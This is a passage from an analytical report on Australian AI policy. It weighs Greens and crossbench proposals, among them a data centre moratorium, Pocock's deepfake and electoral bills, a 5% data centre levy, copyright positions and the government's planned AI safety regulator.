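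State governments and councils make most planning decisions, and Hanson-Young has not explained which federal power would stop construction on a site that a state has already approved. The length of the pause would also depend on Labor, because construction would remain paused if its planned bill stalled.

Some evidence from the inquiry supports her view that the current process is weak. In September, The Point's *Developer’s legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development* reported a witness or submitter's allegation that New South Wales officials had skipped consultation with key agencies on a data centre and gas-fired power station after the developer threatened to sue. If true, this is a failure of state planning, and it is unclear whether national standards would correct it.

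Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026) reports that councils, like the Greens, wanted governments to halt developments ahead of the national standards. Not all environmental groups call for a pause. The Climateworks Centre's *Submission to the artificial intelligence and data centres inquiry and report consultation* proposes letting the industry expand and recommends ways to manage the pressure on electricity, land and water.

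The 2026 joint committee disagreed with Hanson-Young and backed more data centres, with conditions. The Greens apparently had no full member on it, since GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026) describes a committee of Labor, the Coalition and one independent. David Pocock's dissent came close to the Greens' position. According to CPA, he wanted to pause all data centre approvals until strict rules were in place, including for centres already built or under construction.

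### The Office of AI and a minister for AI

Shoebridge objected that the Office of AI, which Albanese announced in July 2026, had no legal powers. He called it "another door inside the PMs office for tech lobbyists to knock on" and asked for an independent regulator instead. He also saw it as a way for Albanese to avoid another "rogue Minister" with plans for serious regulation, presumably a reference to Husic.

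He was right about the office's powers, but SBS News reported that its job would be to coordinate the design of the Australian AI Standards across areas such as energy, copyright, education and labour rights. That work has to be done before a regulator has anything to enforce. Shoebridge overstated his case when he said that the government had not "legislated a single enforceable protection", because parliament had changed the Criminal Code in 2024 to cover sexual deepfakes.

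On 7 September the Australian Greens (2026) made Shoebridge their spokesperson on AI as well as digital rights, and he called for a minister for AI alongside the Act. He said the government had been slow to respond because responsibility for AI was spread across departments and a jumble of laws. A single minister could help, and Albanese could appoint one without a vote in parliament. But a new minister can drop a predecessor's policy more easily than an Act. Husic championed the guardrails, but his successor changed course after Husic lost his place in the ministry in May 2025, when Labor's Right faction withdrew its support for him.

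### What the November promises would deliver

Albanese's November plan gave the Greens part of what they had asked for in July by promising a regulator with legal powers, as Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that frontier developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The table compares the Greens' main demands with these promises and with those Albanese made in July.

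| Greens' demand | Government's promise | Would it meet the demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator with legal powers | AI safety regulator that can impose penalties | Mostly, if ministers cannot direct it |
| Testing before release | Independent evaluation of frontier models | Partly; other AI systems are left out |
| Comprehensive AI Act | AI Standards law for data centres and frontier companies | No |
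| Explanations of automated decisions | No new right in the November plan | No |
| Consultation with workers | No new duty on employers in the November plan | No |
| Control over personal data used in training | No new right in the November plan | No |
| Payment and protection for creators | Law to protect artists' ownership and control | Possibly, depending on the bill |
| Limits on data centres' energy and water use | National framework for both | Partly |
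| Moratorium on new data centres | None | No |

On copyright, the Greens' petition demands payment and an end to the use of work without permission. A payment scheme that removed the right to refuse would meet only the first demand.

The regulator may be the most valuable concession, even though its first duties would cover few companies. Parliament could later extend its powers to employers, banks and government agencies by amending one law. The Greens would then be arguing about how far those powers should reach, which is easier than persuading a government to create a regulator.

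## Pocock and other crossbenchers: faster rules, copyright protection and a levy

The Greens have published a long list of demands for an AI Act, but no draft legislation. David Pocock has introduced bills in the Senate on the narrower subjects of faked images and voices, and of AI in election material. He has also proposed a tax on data centres and written a 69-page dissent to the 2026 joint committee's report. Other crossbenchers have done much less on AI.

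### Deadlines in 2024

Pocock attached additional comments to both reports of the 2024 Senate committee, and each time his main complaint was that rules were coming too slowly. His October comments on the interim report, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, called for a ban on all generative AI content in election material at the next federal election. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without the technology and could hold one more while parliament worked out lasting rules. He cited South Korea, which has a similar ban for the 90 days before an election.

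Pocock was mostly worried about deepfake videos and cloned voices, but his ban would also have covered a leaflet that a candidate drafted with a chatbot. Nobody can reliably detect that kind of drafting, and it deceives no one about who is speaking. A ban on realistic fakes alone would have been easier to enforce.

He also wanted the Privacy Act to make political parties disclose where they collect personal data and how they use it, including whether it could train AI models. Registered parties are exempt from most of the Act, so voters have little way of finding out what a party's database holds. The exemption also means that the rule on automated decisions, which starts on 10 December 2026, will not apply to parties.

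In November, Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all 13 of the committee's final recommendations but said that some needed to go "further, faster". He added four of his own:

- legislation for the mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period;
- priority for the government's electoral communications bill, amended to ban AI in electoral matter before the election;
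- money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget;
- an urgent bill to strengthen copyright law and clarify how it applies to generative AI, with separate funding for a copyright register and more enforcement.

The guardrails deadline was ambitious. Consultation had closed only in early October, and the government had not yet chosen among its three options.

His case on elections was stronger. Tom Rogers, a former electoral commissioner, had told the committee that electoral law does not regulate the content of properly authorised political advertisements. On that account, a party could lawfully publish a fake video of an opponent if it put its own name on the advertisement.

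Parliament passed no ban before the May 2025 election. Pocock then introduced his own bill, the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)*, which was before the Senate in November 2025. It would prohibit materially misleading electoral matter, including deepfakes, and require a label on anything created or modified with digital technology. The prohibition deals directly with the problem Rogers described. But almost every modern leaflet would need a label, a weakness James McGrath and Linda Reynolds also found in the government's 2024 bill.

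The safety centre is the only demand that Labor has clearly met. Pocock had relied on evidence from Greg Sadler of the advocacy group Good Ancestors Project, who wanted a British-style institute to study the risks of next-generation systems. The government already had a National AI Centre, but its job was to promote adoption, which Sadler thought competed with safety.

Labor announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a year after Pocock's request and eight months after the budget he had in mind. In a House debate that July, the Labor MP Alison Byrnes cited Australia's work with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as evidence that safety was a priority (Byrnes, *Private Members' Bill*, 2025), although Australia did not yet have an institute of its own. The new body is roughly what Pocock had asked for. The Greens complain that it has no powers, but the British institute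 is not a regulator either.

### The deepfake bill

On 24 November 2025 Pocock introduced the Online Safety and Other Legislation Amendment (My Face, My Rights) Bill. Parliament had already made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, but Pocock said there was "very little that you can do as an Australian" about other fakes (quoted in Biometric Update's *Australian MP wants to follow Denmark*). In his *New bill to protect identity in deepfake future* (2025), he pointed to new warnings about AI-assisted scams and called the government "asleep at the wheel".

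The bill would protect Australian adults and children whose face or voice appears in a realistic but false image, recording or video that someone made or significantly altered with technology. Making a deepfake would remain legal, but according to Dundas Lawyers' *Bill to allow victims of AI deepfakes to sue for emotional damages*, Australian residents would be prohibited from posting one online if they know that the person shown does not consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025* lists exemptions for law enforcement, legal proceedings, and medical or scientific purposes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, could set further conditions.

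A victim who wanted the material taken down would go through these steps:

1. The victim complains to the platform or to the person who posted the deepfake, who has 48 hours to remove it.
2. If it stays up, the victim complains to the eSafety Commissioner, who can investigate.
3. The commissioner can issue a removal notice, and the recipient then normally has 24 hours to comply.

Individuals who post the material or ignore a notice could face civil penalties of up to $165,000, and companies up to $825,000. *Victims of AI deepfakes could sue for emotional damages under new bill* (2025), a summary on Kate Chaney's website, nevertheless describes the bill as an attempt to "criminalise" sharing.

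The victim could also sue without waiting for the commissioner. To succeed, the victim would have to show that an adult used or shared the deepfake without consent, and knew that it was artificial or was reckless about it. The victim must also have suffered some detriment, even if only embarrassment, or the other person must have profited. A court could award damages for emotional distress, order the person to hand over profits or apologise, and have the material destroyed.

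This would fill a gap in existing law. As Dundas Lawyers point out, a defamation claim requires serious harm to reputation, which many victims of a faked voice could not prove. People have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy since June 2025, but an actor whose face appears in a fake advertisement may struggle to show that anything private was involved.

The bill is weaker against scams, which Pocock gave as one reason for the bill. According to Dundas Lawyers, the commissioner can issue a removal notice only after a breach of the posting rule, and only Australian residents can breach that rule. A fake investment video posted from overseas might therefore stay up. Parliament could fix this by making the removal power depend on where the victim lives.

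Satire is a harder problem. A comedian who posts a realistic but obviously joking fake of a prime minister without consent would seem to break the posting rule unless the commissioner made an exception. Anyone sued over a fake could use the defences in defamation law, including honest opinion, but these are a poor fit for material that is false by definition. It would help to exempt parody that no reasonable viewer would believe.

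The bill has stalled. Pocock said he might ask the Senate to send it to a committee in 2026, and Digital Policy Alert still listed it as under deliberation in the middle of that year.

### A 5% levy on data centre revenue

Pocock turned to data centres after campaigning for a 25% tax on gas exports. In June 2026, he argued in *We Cannot let Data Centres be a repeat* that Australia had let foreign companies extract its gas while paying too little tax, and was about to do the same with AI. He called the government's approach, which then relied mostly on voluntary standards, "remarkably weak". Albanese promised mandatory standards a month later.

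The comparison with gas is stronger on tax avoidance than on bargaining power. A gas company has to operate where the gas is, but a technology company can build a data centre in another country if Australia charges too much. Australia still has some bargaining power, since AAP's *Senator questions benefits of AI data centre hub boom* reports that the country attracted the second-highest data centre investment in the world in 2025.

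Pocock disputes the claim that data centres make up for jobs lost to AI. He said that whenever he asked about those losses, the responsible minister pointed to investment in data centres. Three large operators, AirTrunk, CDC and NextDC, reported 259, 356 and 381 permanent staff respectively, fewer than 1,000 in total. Construction employs more people, but only temporarily, and Pocock argues that it takes workers away from building homes.

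In October he proposed a 5% levy on data centre revenue. The Point reports his estimate that it would raise $500 million, about what the government spends each year on new social and affordable housing through the Housing Australia Future Fund. That implies data centre revenue of $10 billion a year, which can be roughly checked against the company figures he published in June.

| Company | Total income | Taxable income | Tax payable | 5% of total income |
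|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $3.4 billion | $203 million | $61 million | $170 million |
| Microsoft Datacenter (Australia) | $1.5 billion | None | None | $75 million |
| Google Australia | Just over $2 billion | $483 million | $132 million | About $100 million |

The three companies had a combined income of about $6.9 billion, so a 5% levy on all of it would raise about $345 million. Other operators could make up the difference between this and Pocock's estimate, and the industry is growing quickly. But much of Google's income, such as its advertising sales, has little to do with renting out computers. Pocock's estimate is plausible only if "data centre revenue" includes sales of cloud services from data centres as well as rent for space in them.

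That wider definition could apply the levy twice. If Amazon rents space from another operator, the operator would pay 5% on the rent and Amazon would pay 5% on the cloud services it sells from the same building. The law would need a credit for levy already paid, which would reduce the revenue raised.

Pocock wants to tax revenue because companies can shrink their taxable profits, for example by paying large fees to a parent company overseas. Microsoft's data centre company, which had $1.5 billion in income and no tax payable, shows why this appeals to him. But a levy on revenue makes no allowance for real costs, so a new operator making a genuine loss would still have to pay. For Amazon Web Services, the levy would equal 84% of reported taxable income. Whether that is a fair correction or a heavy penalty depends on how far the reported taxable income understates what the company really earns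 in Australia.

The government's planned standards would instead require larger data centres to cover their own electricity and infrastructure costs. This would protect households from some of those costs, but it would not give the public a share of the revenue, which is what Pocock means by a fair return.

Pocock cannot introduce the levy himself. Under the Constitution, a bill that imposes a tax cannot start in the Senate, and the Senate cannot amend one. In the House, only a minister can propose a new tax. Pocock could still demand the levy in return for supporting another bill, but Labor will seldom need his vote.

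### The dissent to the 2026 joint committee

Pocock took part in the joint committee, though GetUp named Kate Chaney as the committee's only independent. He was presumably a participating member, who can question witnesses and write a dissent but cannot vote.

He had lost confidence in the committee by October, when he complained that the prime minister's office had vetted the committee's open letter. The Queenslander quotes him as saying the committee's work was "being used to serve a political purpose". He seems to have objected mainly to the process, since Jo Briskey, the chair, said members had reached consensus on the letter itself.

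Pocock disagreed with Labor and the Coalition over the final report. According to CPA, he accused them of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He said their recommendations were silent or too weak on the issues that worry people most, and focused on "vaguely articulated benefits" and unrealistic promises of leverage over the companies.

#### Data centres

Pocock repeated his call for the 5% levy and wanted all data centre approvals to stop until strict rules were law. His pause differs slightly from the Greens' moratorium, under which Sarah Hanson-Young would stop both approval and construction, but only of hyperscale centres. Because Pocock's pause applies to centres of any size, it could delay a modest facility for a hospital or a bank. A minimum size would avoid this with little effect on his aims.

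His rules on energy are more detailed than the Greens' demands. Operators would not be allowed to use gas as a primary source of power. This would most affect companies that would rather build their own gas plants than wait for a grid connection, because they would have to wait longer for power.

He would also stop operators from gaming the requirement to add renewable energy. A company that buys power from a wind farm already under construction can call its data centre green, even though the purchase adds no supply to meet the extra demand. The rule works only if the company pays for generation that nobody would otherwise have built, which regulators often find hard to establish.

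Pocock wants data centre operators to keep diesel backup generators to a minimum and lose the fuel tax credit, a refund of the excise that businesses pay on fuel for machinery. Losing the refund would have little effect on a data centre that runs its generators only for tests and blackouts, but it would discourage operators from running them regularly when grid power is expensive. Such regular use would give neighbours the most reason to complain about noise and fumes.

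Pocock also wants genuine consultation with communities and a continuing role for councils in planning decisions. This would be hard to reconcile with the single national framework Albanese has promised, since operators want one set of rules partly to avoid arguing with each council separately.

Pocock wants the new rules to apply, after a transition period, to data centres already operating or under construction, and he has good reason. The Point cites an ABC report that some of the largest AI data centres will not have to meet the government's standards because the new laws are not expected to apply retrospectively. Announcing strict rules in July and legislating them the following year also gives companies a reason to get approval quickly. Limits on gas and diesel can apply to an existing building if the operator has time to adapt, but consultation on that building would come too late.

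#### Copyright

Pocock asked for an urgent copyright bill in 2024, but in 2026 he asked the government to leave copyright law unchanged, enforce it, and help creators and AI companies negotiate licences. Both positions aim to protect creators. The bill he wanted in 2024 would have strengthened their rights, and he now fears that any new law would weaken them. He said Australia "must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands", meaning a place where companies go to avoid rules that apply elsewhere.

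The committee's majority also says it wants creators to keep control of their work, and Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) quotes the committee's co-chair, Jonno Duniam, to that effect. The disagreement is about whether creators would keep the right to refuse under a new payment mechanism.

Pocock has a strong case on AI training inside Australia because existing law has no exception for text and data mining. A company that copied Australian novels into a training set here would generally need permission, so it would have to negotiate with the copyright owners. A law that guaranteed access at a fixed price would remove the owners' bargaining power.

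Pocock's approach offers much less to creators whose work companies have already copied overseas, which was the problem the committee raised in its letter. Australian copyright law does not usually apply to copying in another country, so firmer enforcement at home would not get those creators paid. Making payment a condition of selling a model in Australia might, but that would require the kind of new law he wants to delay.

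He would allow changes only after full public consultation, modelling of the effects on copyright worldwide, and consent from a majority of rights holders. The last condition is probably unworkable as it stands, because copyright arises automatically. Almost anyone who has taken a photograph or written a long email is a rights holder, and Australia has no register of them. The government could ask the societies that collect royalties for writers, musicians and artists, but many creators do not belong to one. A majority could also sign away the rights of a minority that objected. Letting each creator opt in would protect individuals better than a vote.

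#### Frontier AI and the charge of complacency

Pocock has described the dangers of advanced AI more starkly than most Australian politicians. In his June article he wrote that the technology "even poses an existential risk to us as a species". In the dissent he objected to the major parties' support for frontier training in Australia without adequate safeguards. But the demands CPA reports are about data centres and copyright, and would not make AI models safer.

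The committee went further on that subject in its October letter. Its members wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. They also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. According to Xinhua, Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach.

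A company could avoid the condition on training by training its model in Texas and selling it in Sydney, so Pocock was right to doubt this kind of leverage. The duties Albanese announced in November apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, so they should apply more widely than a condition on local training.

Pocock's charge that Labor and the Coalition do not take AI's risks seriously is too broad, because both supported a safety regulator, which neither had done in 2025. The charge is fairer on jobs. He cites a warning from Barney Glover, the Jobs and Skills Australia commissioner, that AI could eliminate more than 600,000 jobs. Dynamic Business describes the majority's proposals on work as consulting staff, building skills and sharing productivity gains with workers. These could help people whose jobs change, but offer little to those who lose them. Pocock's levy could fund some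 support, although he has compared its revenue with spending on housing rather than on help for these workers.

### Lambie and the House independents

Tasmanian senator Jacqui Lambie shares Pocock's suspicion of the data centre boom. The Point reports that she warned against "rolling out the red carpet" for foreign technology companies. She told parliament in 2026 that she had heard the companies were pressing the government for a copyright deal and threatening to withhold data centres without one.

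In July, the Greens' *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (2026) responded to reports that Anthropic was seeking 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Australia while lobbying on copyright. A clear licensing system could give the company the legal certainty it wants, as could a right to copy for free. Lambie's remarks are a warning to the government and do not amount to a plan for regulation.

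In the House of Representatives, independents have concentrated on particular harms. Zali Steggall introduced the Stop the Lies Bill in 2023 to require truth in political advertising, and Pocock's proposals on elections built on it. In July 2025 Kate Chaney, the member for Curtin in Western Australia, introduced a bill that would have made it an offence to download or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. The material itself was already illegal.

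Chaney's bill targets AI tools built to generate child sexual abuse material. These tools have no legitimate use outside police work and similar investigations, so the bill avoids much of the argument over how to define high-risk AI. Its narrow scope is also a limit, because offenders can misuse general-purpose image generators. Preventing that would mean requiring developers to test and restrict their models.
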